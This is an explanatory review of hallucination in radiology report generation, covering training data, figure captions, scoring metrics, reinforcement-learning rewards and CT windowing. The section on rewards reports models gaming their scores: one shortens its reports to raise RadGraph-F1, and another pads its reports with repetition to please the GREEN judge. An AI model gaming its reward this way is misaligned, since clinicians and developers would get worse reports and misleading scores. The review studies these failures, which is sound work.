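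Training with the additional inputs reduced the share of findings sections with such a word from 22.9% to 10.7%. For impressions, the short summaries at the end of reports, the share fell from 43.8% to 25.8%. Kang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable word, so this method doesn't prevent these statements. Some of the words can also describe a single image, so the true rates of these statements may be lower.

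Adding inputs to a model that hasn't learned to use them is less promising. In *CCD*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) added sections of the radiologist's report to the prompt of LLaVA-Med v1.5 without retraining it. With all the sections, the F1 score fell from 54.2% to 43.2% for pleural effusion and from 43.1% to 22.2% for atelectasis, though it rose for an enlarged heart, consolidation and pulmonary edema. The Comparison section alone lowered the scores for all five findings, probably because it refers to earlier images that the model didn't have. The drops could come from missed findings, invented ones or both.

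Kang and colleagues also found that supplying context only at test time made little difference. It raised the findings score from 40.2% to 40.9% and left the impressions score almost unchanged. Supplying context in both training and testing raised the findings score from 40.2% to 43.4% and the impressions score from 52.7% to 57.1%.

### Invented context and invented lesions

Training reports contain details that cannot be inferred from the image, which explains well why models invent phone calls, views and comparisons. The evidence that this also explains invented lesions is much weaker, because experiments that changed how much context models invented had little effect on their findings. MAIRA-2 scored the same for findings whether or not it ever received the side view and Technique section. In Kang and colleagues' single-image test, training with context roughly halved the invented comparisons,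 but the findings score rose by less than half a point and the impressions score fell by one point.

These scores combine missed and invented findings, so more missed lesions could hide a small drop in invented ones. Nguyen and colleagues' count can't show such a drop either, because it looks only for words about context. A report that invents a large effusion and mentions nothing else counts as free of hallucinations. Zou and colleagues instead exclude anything that the image alone cannot confirm or refute, so the two papers' hallucination rates measure almost entirely different errors.

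General-purpose models such as GPT-5.1 also invented findings in Wang and Li's tests, and hospital reports are probably a small part of those models' training data. Most of the invented findings, such as effusions and enlarged hearts, are often visible on a frontal radiograph, so when a training report mentions one, the image usually shows it. The main exceptions are findings that were too small to see after the image was resized or were visible only on another view. Training on reports that mention these findings could directly cause a model to invent a lesion.

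### Visible findings that the report leaves out

Reports also omit findings that the image does show. Some radiologists list only the abnormalities most likely to matter. According to *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), chest X-ray reports often omit medical devices or barely mention them. About 23% of the 3.1 million Mayo Clinic studies used in the paper were labeled as containing at least one line or tube, but the labels came from the reports, so the true share may be higher.

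If radiologists mention an old rib fracture in only 30% of the patients who visibly have one, the same loss calculation trains the model to give mentioning it a 30% probability, even when the fracture is obvious. With greedy decoding, the model may never mention the fracture, however well its encoder detects it. A hospital that wants every old fracture reported would count these as missed findings, although the model is reproducing omissions in its training reports.

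Ilse and colleagues partly compensated for this by training an encoder on labels for lines and tubes as well as on the reports, which improved its results on lines and tubes. But labels taken from reports still omit any device that the radiologist didn't mention.

Rewriting reports can make such omissions worse. If a language model expands a short report and fills the gaps with "the bones are normal", the training text will wrongly rule out a fracture that the report didn't mention. The rewriting rules in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) therefore forbid assuming that an unreported structure is normal. They also forbid treating a patient's history as a finding on the current image, so that "known heart failure" isn't rewritten as an enlarged heart the radiologist never described.

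## What do captions from medical papers teach a model?

Hospitals rarely publish their images and reports, so many developers train on figures from scientific papers instead. PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Library of Medicine, offers millions of articles for download, and nearly every figure in them has a caption. But authors write captions to make a point about a case or an experiment, rather than to describe the image as a radiologist does in a report.

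### From article to training pair

The archive supplies each article as a package of image files and a structured text file that links every figure to its caption. A program follows the links and saves the pairs. In *BiomedCLIP*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) collected 15.3 million pairs this way and called them PMC-15M. They trained BiomedCLIP, the label-matching model in Wang and Li's count of hallucinations, contrastively on these pairs.

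PMC-OA, an earlier collection, is smaller and more selective. Its developers searched captions for words such as "MRI", used a classifier to discard non-medical figures, and turned the remaining 381,096 figures into 1.65 million pairs. *BIOMEDICA* (Lozano, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection, which has 24 million pairs from six million articles. However, 57% of its images are plots and charts, while 17% are clinical images or microscopy.

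Radiology is a small part of these collections, though estimates differ. According to Zhang and colleagues, PMC-15M has no more radiology images than MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,110, so radiology images would be at most 2.5% of its pairs. In *Open-PMC-18M*, Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari and colleagues (2025) split BIOMEDICA's compound figures into single panels and classified 18% of the resulting 18 million images, about 3.2 million, as radiology. The estimates differ partly because the second counts panels instead of whole figures.

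### One caption for four panels

About half of the images in PMC-15M are compound figures, which have several panels under one caption. Here is an invented example:

> Figure 2. A 54-year-old man with fever and weight loss. (A) Chest radiograph with an opacity in the right upper lobe (arrow). (B) CT shows a thick-walled cavity. (C) Biopsy with granulomas. Culture confirmed tuberculosis. (D) Radiograph after six months of treatment.

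| Phrase | Where it belongs | Can the panel show it? |
|---|---|---|
| "fever and weight loss" | Patient's history | No |
| "opacity in the right upper lobe" | A | Yes |
| "thick-walled cavity" | B | Yes |
| "granulomas" | C | Yes, under a microscope |
| "Culture confirmed tuberculosis" | Laboratory result | No |
| "after six months of treatment" | D | No |

Panel D shows clear lungs, which the caption doesn't mention because a doctor reading the paper can see them.

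If the software keeps the figure whole, the caption matches the figure, but nothing indicates which words describe which panel. The panels also become small. The largest input Zhang and colleagues tried was 336 × 336 pixels, which leaves at most 168 × 168 for each panel of a two-by-two figure.

Splitting a figure into panels can make its caption less accurate. In *Open-PMC-18M*, every panel keeps the caption of the whole figure. A radiograph of clear lungs could therefore be paired with a caption about an opacity in the right upper lobe, and training on that pair would reward a model for reporting a finding that is not in the image.

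Another problem is that Lozano and colleagues' models process only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a caption. Half of BIOMEDICA's captions have 64 tokens or fewer, but captions over the limit lose their end, which usually describes the last panels.

### Arrows, diagnoses and striking cases

Authors draw arrows and circles on figures to point out abnormalities, so a model could learn to treat an arrow as a sign of disease. In *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology*, Denner, Bujotzek and colleagues (2024) drew red markers around known findings on chest X-rays and asked BiomedCLIP to identify the findings. They measured how well it ranked the correct finding, where guessing scores 50%. On the test images from PadChest-GR, a collection with marked findings, adding a circle raised the score from 62.1% to 77.5%, and also mentioning the circle in the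 text prompt raised it to 79.1%.

This fits the idea that BiomedCLIP learned what markers mean from papers, but a circle also shows where the finding is. Cropping the image to the same area, with no marker, raised the score to 74.4%, so most of the gain may come from the location alone. Every marker pointed to a real finding, so the experiment doesn't show whether an arrow on a healthy lung would make a model report a finding that isn't there.

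Captions also include information from other tests. One caption for a chest CT describes a cavity in the lung and adds, "This was the primary malignant lesion in this patient." A scan can suggest cancer, but confirming it usually takes a biopsy. A model trained on many such captions may learn to give a diagnosis when it should describe only what is visible in the image.

Captions also omit visible findings that don't matter to the paper. Zhang and colleagues matched 980 hospital chest X-rays with the most similar images from PMC-15M and compared the findings in the reports with those in the captions. BiomedCLIP's matches recovered fewer of the enlarged hearts noted in the reports than the general-purpose CLIP's did. The researchers suggest that captions may list conditions less completely than reports do. Before this comparison, they had used BiomedCLIP to score how well each candidate X-ray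 matched its caption, and discarded the lowest-scoring 90% of pairs. They chose that cutoff, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the captions were wrong.

The images are also lower quality. The median BIOMEDICA image is 709 by 476 pixels, far smaller than the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR-JPG, and a single image often contains several panels. Authors also crop figures and choose one slice from a scan that may have hundreds. If a caption names a small nodule that the published figure no longer shows, the model can learn to predict the nodule only from other clues. The same is true of findings that disappear when software shrinks a radiograph.

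Finally, journals prefer unusual or severe cases. Suppose a disease appears in half of the published images of a given type but in only 2% of a hospital's patients. If a shadow is 10 times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it, seeing the shadow would imply a 91% chance of disease in the published images but a 17% chance in the hospital's patients. The published descriptions of these collections sort images by type, such as CT or microscopy, but not by whether the patient was healthy.

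### Conversations written without the image

LLaVA-Med, which answered Yes to every question in the chest X-ray audit, learned from captions in two stages. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023, *LLaVA-Med*) started with LLaVA, a general vision-language model. In the first stage, they showed it 600,000 images from PMC-15M, asked it to describe each one, and used the original caption as the correct answer. This stage changed only the projector.

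For the second stage, Li and colleagues selected 60,000 single-panel figures (chest X-rays, CT, MRI and two kinds of pathology image) and had GPT-4 write conversations about them as questions and answers. They gave GPT-4 each figure's caption and, in one version of the data, sentences from the article that mentioned the figure, but not the image itself. They instructed it to write about visual aspects, to avoid words such as "caption", and to refer to the information as being "in the image". They then trained the projector and the language model on these conversations and left the vision encoder unchanged.

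In the conversation about the CT scan with the cavity, the user asks where the lesion is, and the assistant answers that it is in the posterior part of the right upper lobe. The word "posterior" comes from the article's text, not from the caption, and GPT-4 had no way to check whether the published slice shows it. The prompt also asked for caution and no diagnoses, but a model without the image cannot tell which statements in a caption describe something visible.

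This method probably also makes positive answers more common. Captions mostly mention what is present, so they give GPT-4 little basis for writing questions about absent findings. Li and colleagues print two conversations, one written by GPT-4 and one used as an example in its prompt. Each includes one question about whether a particular abnormality is present, and both answers are positive. Two conversations are weak evidence, and the paper doesn't report how often the answer is yes or no across all 60,000 conversations. If the pattern holds, captions teach a model to say that findings are present, which is the opposite of what it would learn from hospital reports full of sentences such as "no pleural effusion".

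The main test of LLaVA-Med's conversations could easily miss invented findings. GPT-4 graded the answers to 193 questions by comparing them with the caption and the article's text, again without the image. In one example, LLaVA-Med was asked about devices and answered that there appeared to be several, which might include catheters in a central vein or the pulmonary artery. Li and colleagues present this conversation as a success, although the only device the caption mentions is a breathing tube.

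### Do cleaner pairs help?

*Advancing Medical Representation Learning Through High-Quality Data* (Baghbanzadeh, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) has the best-controlled comparison. Its dataset, Open-PMC, contains 2.2 million single panels. GPT-4o divided each caption into parts, and other software matched each part to its panel by the panel's letter. A panel without a readable letter kept the whole caption. The dataset also includes summaries of the article's text about each figure.

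To test the effect of splitting figures into panels, researchers trained one encoder on 792,000 whole figures and another on the same number of panels. Both encoders then classified radiology images by matching them to text labels.

| Test images | F1, whole figures | F1, single panels |
|---|---|---|
| Children's chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Breast ultrasound | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Abdominal CT, axial | 20.8% | 26.7% |
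| Abdominal CT, coronal | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| Abdominal CT, sagittal | 18.6% | 20.9% |

Training on single panels gave better results on all five sets, but the smallest gains could be chance, since the standard deviation assumed elsewhere in the paper is about 2 points. The test images also have one panel each, so some of the benefit may come from training on images with the same layout.

The article summaries made less difference. They were tested on retrieval, meaning how often the matching text or image was among the encoder's top 200 choices, and the average rose from 16.0% to 16.2%. Scores rose slightly for chest X-rays and more for eye images, but fell for pathology. The fall is uncertain because another table in the paper lists the same pathology scores with and without the summaries.

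Splitting figures into panels had mixed effects at a larger scale. In *Open-PMC-18M*, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues compared training on 6 million whole figures with training on 18 million panels cut from the same source. Average F1 for radiology classification rose from 30.3% to 36.7% with the panels, but F1 fell on all three abdominal CT sets. Image-to-report retrieval for chest X-rays also fell, from 25.0% to 22.6%. Giving every panel the full caption may have cancelled some of the benefit of splitting, but the comparison can't confirm this because the training sets also differed in size.

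Lozano and colleagues tested a different kind of cleaning. They trained one model on all 24 million BIOMEDICA pairs and another on the 6 million left after removing plots, tables and similar figures. They repeated the smaller set more often so that both models saw about the same number of examples. The model trained on the smaller set had higher average classification accuracy (47.7%, compared with 41.4%) and was better at retrieval. Two thirds of the classification gain came from a single skin-image task, where accuracy rose from 23.1% to 65.8%.

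On chest X-rays, filtering raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.7%, but the general-purpose model from which both versions started had scored 60.9% before training on any of these captions. Captions can still help an encoder with chest X-rays. Zhang and colleagues found that BiomedCLIP detected pneumonia better than BioViL, an encoder trained on hospital reports, even when BiomedCLIP's classifier had only a tenth of the labelled examples.

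All of these experiments measured classification or retrieval. None tested report writing or counted invented findings, so the evidence that cleaner captions would reduce hallucination is indirect.

### Other explanations for LLaVA-Med's answers

LLaVA-Med's training on captions could explain why it always answered Yes, but so could its encoder. Li and colleagues kept the encoder fixed during both stages of training, so the model could not learn to detect anything the encoder missed. They used CLIP's encoder in most experiments. Replacing it with BiomedCLIP's raised the average score on three sets of medical questions from 73.9% to 75.4%, after further training on those sets.

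The replacement doesn't always help. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2026) compared both encoders with two sizes of language model. BiomedCLIP's encoder was about 6 points more accurate on VQA-RAD with either language model, but 7 and 5 points less accurate on SLAKE, another set of questions about radiology images. The tests scored short answers for accuracy and didn't separate invented findings from missed ones.

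The answer format may also matter, because LLaVA-Med was trained to hold conversations rather than to give one-word answers. On the yes/no questions in VQA-RAD, it scored 61.4% without further training, barely above the general LLaVA model's 59.2%. After nine rounds of training on VQA-RAD questions, it scored 80.9% with the same type of encoder. Some of that gain may come from memorising, because VQA-RAD uses the same images for training and testing.

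Med-Flamingo was trained on medical publications and textbooks. Zhang and colleagues found that it gave almost the same answer for every image in their classification tests. They think this is because it was trained on open-ended questions, which left it poor at choosing from a fixed list.

To isolate the effect of the conversations, researchers would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the conversations' writer could see the images, then count each copy's invented findings. Li and colleagues compared three versions of their data, but GPT-4 wrote all three without seeing the images.

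## Do scores and training rewards favour plausible wording?

Radiologists don't have time to mark thousands of generated reports, so developers use software to score each one against the reference report. A score that overlooks invented findings misleads people who compare models. It affects what a model writes only if developers also use it to train the model or to decide which version to keep.

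### What the scores compare

The simplest scores count shared words. ROUGE-1 is usually calculated as

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the generated report + words in the reference report)

Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.", which has nine words.

| Generated report | Words | Shared | ROUGE-1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 8 | 7 | 0.82 | Misses the effusion |
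| "There is a small left pleural effusion. Small left pneumothorax." | 10 | 8 | 0.84 | Invents a pneumothorax |
| "Small effusion on the left without pneumothorax." | 7 | 4 | 0.50 | None |

The only accurate report gets the lowest score because it uses different words. BLEU counts shared runs of words, usually up to four words long, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Neither gives extra weight to the word "no". This is why Pino and colleagues could submit the same normal report for every patient and score close to the best models on word overlap.

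BERTScore compares words by meaning rather than spelling. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, and the score measures how similar the lists are. This helps it match synonyms, but "small effusion" and "no effusion" can still score as similar because they appear in similar sentences.

Other scores extract the medical content first. CheXbert labels both reports for the same 14 observations as the CheXpert program and compares the labels. The labels don't record the side or size of a finding, so an effusion on the wrong side counts as correct. An invented finding outside the 14 categories doesn't affect the score. RadGraph-F1 extracts medical terms and the relations between them, such as "small" describing "effusion", and measures how many the two reports share. RadCliQ is a weighted combination of BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph-F1,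 and a lower value is better.

The newest scores use a language model as a judge. GREEN's judge lists the findings that match and the errors that matter clinically, including findings that the reference report doesn't contain. The score is

GREEN = matching findings ÷ (matching findings + significant errors)

Correct statements of normal findings count as matches, so a report with five of them and one invented pneumothorax scores 5/6, or 0.83. A report with no matches scores 0 whether it contains one invented finding or five.

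### The same findings in another style

A fair score should not change when a radiologist rewords a report without changing its meaning. *Reporting Practice Matters* tested this by having o3, an OpenAI model, rewrite reference reports in up to twelve ways, such as using a structured list or condensing the normal findings. Thirteen radiologists reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and judged that the differences would not affect treatment in 98.8% of the pairs.

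In one case, the model CheXagent missed an old granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) but correctly described the rest of the chest as normal. GREEN scored its report 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a rewritten reference that summarised the normal findings in fewer words. The report and its one error were the same both times, but GREEN counted no matching statements the second time.

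The researchers repeated the comparison with nine models on four chest X-ray collections. For each rewrite, they measured how much each model's average score changed, in units of the score's usual spread across models and collections. Averaged over the types of rewrite, the middle half of these changes spanned 0.08 units for CRIMSON (a newer judge), 0.25 for GREEN, 0.51 for RadCliQ and 0.74 for RadGraph-F1.

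Shifts of this size can change which model scores better. Against the original MIMIC-CXR references, the model Libra had a better RadCliQ score than CheXOne. CheXOne was ahead after six of the twelve rewrites, Libra was ahead after two, and the other four showed no clear difference.

Sometimes a single word accounts for much of the effect. The model MedVersa uses "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on one of the collections, while MedGemma-4B uses it in 0.7%. When the rewritten references described the heart and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) together as a "cardiomediastinal silhouette", MedVersa's RadCliQ score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma's worsened by 0.13.

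These measurement errors show that a model can gain points by writing like the radiologist who wrote the reference. The study didn't train any models on the scores, so it can't show that models learn to write this way.

### How strongly do scores penalise inventions?

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, tested nine scores on 30 cases in which three radiologists had agreed on how to rank several generated reports. Three of the cases concerned false findings. GREEN, CheXbert and BERTScore ranked none of the three correctly, while BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph-F1 each got one right. RadCliQ and CRIMSON got all three right.

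Three cases are very few. CRIMSON's perfect result on all 30 cases is less impressive than it looks, because its developers wrote the test to cover the situations they had designed the score for. GREEN's failures are more informative, because GREEN is supposed to count false findings.

CRIMSON ignores normal statements and gives each abnormal finding a weight: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change treatment but isn't urgent, 0.25 if it matters little, and 0 if it is expected at the patient's age. Leaving out the partial deductions for details such as the wrong side, the basic formula for a patient with significant findings is

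score = (weight of correct findings − weight of false findings) ÷ weight of findings in the reference report

If the reference report contains only a moderate effusion (weight 0.5) and the model reports it along with an invented nodule (also 0.5), the score is 0. A normal report would also score 0 for this patient. If the model instead invents a tension pneumothorax, a life-threatening form of collapsed lung with a weight of 1, the score is negative, and a further step that keeps negative scores above −1 makes it −0.33. Like RadMatch, CRIMSON treats an abnormal finding as false if the radiologist didn't mention it, so it can also penalise true findings.

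Baharoon and colleagues also compared the scores with the number of significant errors that six radiologists counted in reports for 50 patients. The table gives the range of correlations across four sets of reports, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Score | Correlation with radiologists' error counts |
|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.71–0.84 |
| GREEN | 0.65–0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.60–0.80 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.59–0.75 |
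| BLEU | 0.23–0.67 |
| CheXbert | 0.23–0.45 |

The newer scores agree best with radiologists, but ROUGE-L comes surprisingly close to GREEN. The samples are small and the margins of error overlap. The error counts also combine invented and missed findings, so a high correlation doesn't show that a score detects invented findings in particular.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. This could reduce hallucination because a reward can lower the probability of a report that contains a false finding, whereas ordinary training only raises the probability of the words the radiologist wrote.

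Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, used a common method called GRPO. Their model writes eight reports for each radiograph, and the software scores them all against the reference. It then calculates an advantage for each report:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

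Training makes the words in a report more likely if the report's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also penalises large departures from the starting model.

If ROUGE-1 were the reward and the three reports in the first table formed a group, their advantages would be +0.65, +0.77 and −1.41. Training would then favour the report that misses the effusion and the one that invents a pneumothorax over the accurate report. But many groups also contain an accurate report in familiar wording, which would score highest. The overall effect depends on how often reports with familiar wording are also accurate, so researchers have to measure it.

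### Four rewards for the same model

Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM, a chest X-ray model with 8 billion parameters, separately with each of four rewards: RadCliQ, BERTScore, RadGraph-F1 and GLEU, a word-overlap score similar to BLEU. They tested the resulting models on single frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR.

| Reward | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert F1, findings pooled | CheXbert F1, averaged over findings | GREEN | Characters per report |
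|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 raised that score by about one point but made every other score worse, and the reports shrank to less than half their length. Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model increased its reward without doing the task better. Training on any of the other rewards raised RadGraph-F1 by more. One possible reason is that the RadGraph-F1 training used a different version of the score from the one in the table.

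A 93-character report has room for about two short sentences. The model had probably learned to mention only what was most likely to match the reference, in which case most of the fall in the CheXbert scores would come from missed findings. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't count missed and invented findings separately.

RadGraph-F1 can also score nonsense above a sensible report. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, give an example in which a jumble of medical words beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.750, while a sensible report on the same patient scores 0.500. BLEU ranks the two correctly, with 0.029 for the jumble and 0.167 for the sensible report.

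However, RadGraph-F1 did little harm when Guo and colleagues used it as a reward. CheXpert precision, the share of the model's stated findings that the reference report confirms, rose from 52.6% to 52.9%, and recall, the share of the reference report's findings that the model states, rose from 43.1% to 44.0%. Their method regularly resets the model to the version that did best on held-out reports, which may have prevented the kind of collapse that Gundersen and colleagues saw. The outcome therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the score.

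### A judge that rewarded repetition

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead used scores to choose pairs of reports for training. They had CheXagent write four reports for each of about 80,000 MIMIC-CXR examples and used either GREEN or BERTScore to pick the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring reports. They trained the model to favour the higher-scoring report in each pair, using five training methods. The best known, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred report relative to the rejected one.

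When GREEN was the judge and was also used to choose the training settings, the DPO version's reports averaged 140.2 words, 2.5 times the original model's average of 55.8. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words. The other four methods produced average lengths between 63.1 and 111.5 words. Most of the added text repeated earlier statements, either word for word or with slight changes.

The preferred and rejected reports had differed in average length by only 6.9%, so training greatly amplified a small difference. One possible explanation is that the GREEN formula rewards repetition. A report with three matches and one error scores 0.75, but if the judge counts each match again when the model repeats it, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86. Hein and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

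They also tried a version of GREEN that adjusts for length. If a report is longer than the reference, its score is divided by the ratio of the report's length to the reference's. Using this length-adjusted score to choose the settings, without retraining on new pairs, cut the DPO version's reports to 68.7 words.

The effect was much weaker in CheXagent-2, a newer model. Its reports grew from 46.8 to 60.9 words, but they started out shorter than the radiologists' reports, so some of the growth may have been an improvement.

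A judge can agree well with radiologists on ordinary reports and still make a poor reward. The agreement tests contain few reports that repeat everything, because radiologists and untrained models rarely write them. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever raises the score, including reports unlike any that researchers used to check the judge.

But repeating a sentence, whether it is correct or not, doesn't add a new false finding. This experiment is good evidence that GREEN can reward padding, but not that it makes models hallucinate more.

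### Rewards that improved the findings

Several rewards made reports more accurate, including ones that only compare wording. When Guo and colleagues used BLEU-4 as the reward, which counts shared runs of up to four words, CheXpert precision rose from 52.6% to 56.9% and recall from 43.1% to 45.5%. The share of stated findings that the reference didn't support fell by 4.3 percentage points, and the model missed fewer findings. This is some of the clearest evidence available, because most studies report only scores that combine unsupported and missed findings.

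Guo and colleagues suggest that reports with similar wording usually contain similar findings. When the model wrote four reports for the same patient, a report's BLEU-4 score and its F1 score based on CheXpert labels were both above or both below the group's average in 75.6% of cases, and in 80.5% after training. The ROUGE example still holds, but such cases are apparently too rare to determine the overall result.

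Hein and colleagues also found improvements. CheXagent's average across four CheXbert scores rose from 47.9 to between 48.1 and 51.7 with GREEN as the judge, and to between 53.0 and 54.6 with BERTScore. These gains were larger with BERTScore, a general-purpose language score, than with GREEN, a medical judge, possibly because the model exploited GREEN more. For CheXagent-2, the average rose by about one point with GREEN and didn't change with BERTScore.

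Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning may go to common findings. In Gundersen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with RadCliQ raised the CheXbert score of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, from 35.3 to 47.4 when all findings were pooled. When each of the 14 labels counted equally, the score rose only from 20.4 to 22.3. A reward based on whole reports gives a model more training on common findings such as effusions than on rarer ones such as fractures, so it may not correct a language prior that underweights rare findings.

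Rewarding correct labels alone produces accurate reports in unusual wording. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), a model trained with an F1 reward reached a clinical F1 of 0.514 but a BLEU-4 score of only 0.046. Adding a reward for word overlap from the start raised BLEU-4 to 0.081 and lowered clinical F1 to 0.510. That 0.004 drop is weak support for the paper's claim that this sacrifices accuracy for style. Using the two rewards one after the other gave a clinical F1 of 0.516 and a BLEU-4 score of 0.097, so they conflicted little. Guo and colleagues, however, found that training with CheXpert F1 as the reward always collapsed early.

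None of these experiments counted invented findings and found more of them after training. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest. In it, the model also has to identify the region of the image where each finding appears. Rewarding only the location produced well-placed but duplicated findings. Rewarding only the facts produced correct findings in the wrong regions, and the model did worse than with no reward. An effusion assigned to the wrong lung is a claim the image doesn't support, so rewarding only the facts encouraged one kind of false statement. The remedy was to reward locations, findings and the final report together.

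Even rewards designed to reduce hallucination often compare text only with other text. The reward in *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (2026) combines CheXpert labels with GPT-3.5's comparison of generated and reference sentences. It can penalise an invented finding, but the reference report limits how reliably it does so. One part of the reward in *RadHiera* (2025) checks whether every diagnosis in the report's summary also appears in its findings section, so a model that invents an effusion in both sections passes this check.

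### Rewards for correct answers

Rewards can also change how much a model relies on the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) studies the two models from the grey-picture test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version trained further on medical image questions. It also includes a third version, which was trained on about 23,000 medical questions without images. Both retrained versions learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct answer but not the reasoning before it.

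Zafar and colleagues asked each model 400 questions of the same kinds as in the grey-picture test, first with the right image and then with a random one from the same set. A program also checked whether the model's reasoning contained a visual claim, meaning a description of the image that went beyond the information in the question.

| | Original model | Trained on text questions | Trained on image questions |
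|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the right image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Correct with a random image | 43.8% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Answer changes with the image | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Response makes a visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Visual claim and unchanged answer | 38% | 40% | 43% |

The version trained on image questions was slightly more accurate than the original, but its answers changed less often with the image. The contrast was sharpest on VQA-RAD, where its accuracy was 63%, up from the original's 54%, but only 29% of its answers changed with the image, down from 43%. On PMC-VQA, whose training questions it had learned from, its accuracy was 7 points higher than the original's with the right images and 19 points higher with random ones, so much of what it had learned apparently came from the questions and answer options. The test used only 100 questions from this collection,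 but a 19-point gain is unlikely to be chance.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, since the version trained on text alone changed its answers about as often as the original. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Zafar and colleagues didn't include a copy trained on the same image questions by ordinary next-word prediction. Such a copy could have learned the same patterns.

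They call a visual claim "hallucinated visual reasoning" if the model's answer stays the same when the image is swapped. But the claim may be true of the original image, and, as in other swap tests, the same answer may be correct for both images.

Responses that made a visual claim were about as likely to keep their answer as responses overall. The answer stayed the same in 54.5% of responses with a visual claim and 51.8% of all responses for the original model, 53.4% and 50.0% for the version trained on text, and 60.9% and 60.2% for the one trained on images. The increase from 38% to 43% therefore mostly reflects the lower sensitivity to images.

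Some of the claims were certainly invented. When Zafar and colleagues replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal, the version trained on text noted that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but then described the liver as normal in size, with no sign of abnormal density. The researchers compared the visual claims in 50 wrong answers per model with the images to find out how common invented claims were, but the paper doesn't give the results.

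## What is lost when a scan becomes an 8-bit picture?

Some errors start before the vision encoder receives anything, when software converts the scan into an ordinary picture.

A PNG or JPEG picture normally uses 8 bits for the brightness of each pixel, which allows 2⁸ = 256 grey levels. The DICOM files that hospitals store usually have at least 12 bits per pixel, which allows at least 4,096 values. A radiologist's screen can't show all of these clearly at once, but the radiologist can adjust the display and look again, while a model has to work with the version that the software saved.

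### The Hounsfield scale and the window

A CT scanner measures how strongly each small volume of the body weakens X-rays. If μ is this strength, the value in Hounsfield units (HU) is

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ of water) ÷ (μ of water − μ of air)

Water is 0 Hounsfield units (HU) and air is −1,000 HU. Healthy lung, which is mostly air, is around −850 HU, most soft tissue is between 20 and 70 HU, and dense bone is several hundred HU or more.

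To turn these values into grey levels, the software uses a window with centre L and width W:

grey = 255 × (HU − (L − W/2)) / W

Results below 0 become 0 (black), and results above 255 become 255 (white). For example, *Unsupervised Denoising of Real Clinical Low Dose Liver CT* (2026) uses a centre of 40 and a width of 300, so the visible range runs from −110 to 190 HU.

A window wide enough for all 4,096 values puts about 16 HU on each grey level. Grey and white matter in the brain differ by only about 5 HU. Two pixels 5 HU apart get the same grey level about 69% of the time, and otherwise they differ by one level.

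The brain window in *Application analysis of ai technology combined with spiral CT scanning* (2024) has a centre of 40 HU and a width of 80 HU. Each grey level covers 0.31 HU, and grey and white matter are 16 levels apart. But everything below 0 HU is black, including all air-filled lung, and everything above 80 HU is white.

The table applies the formula to typical tissue values. The lung, soft-tissue and bone windows are from *SliceWorld* (2026), which presents a model that writes CT reports.

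| Tissue | HU | All 4,096 values | Lung window (L −600, W 1,500) | Soft-tissue window (L 40, W 400) | Brain window (L 40, W 80) | Bone window (L 400, W 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung with emphysema | −950 | 5 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy lung | −850 | 11 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White matter | 30 | 66 | 235 | 121 | 96 | 65 |
| Grey matter | 35 | 66 | 235 | 124 | 112 | 65 |
| Fresh blood | 65 | 68 | 241 | 143 | 207 | 71 |
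| Spongy bone | 250 | 79 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 102 |
| Dense bone | 750 | 110 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 187 |

*Grey levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white).*

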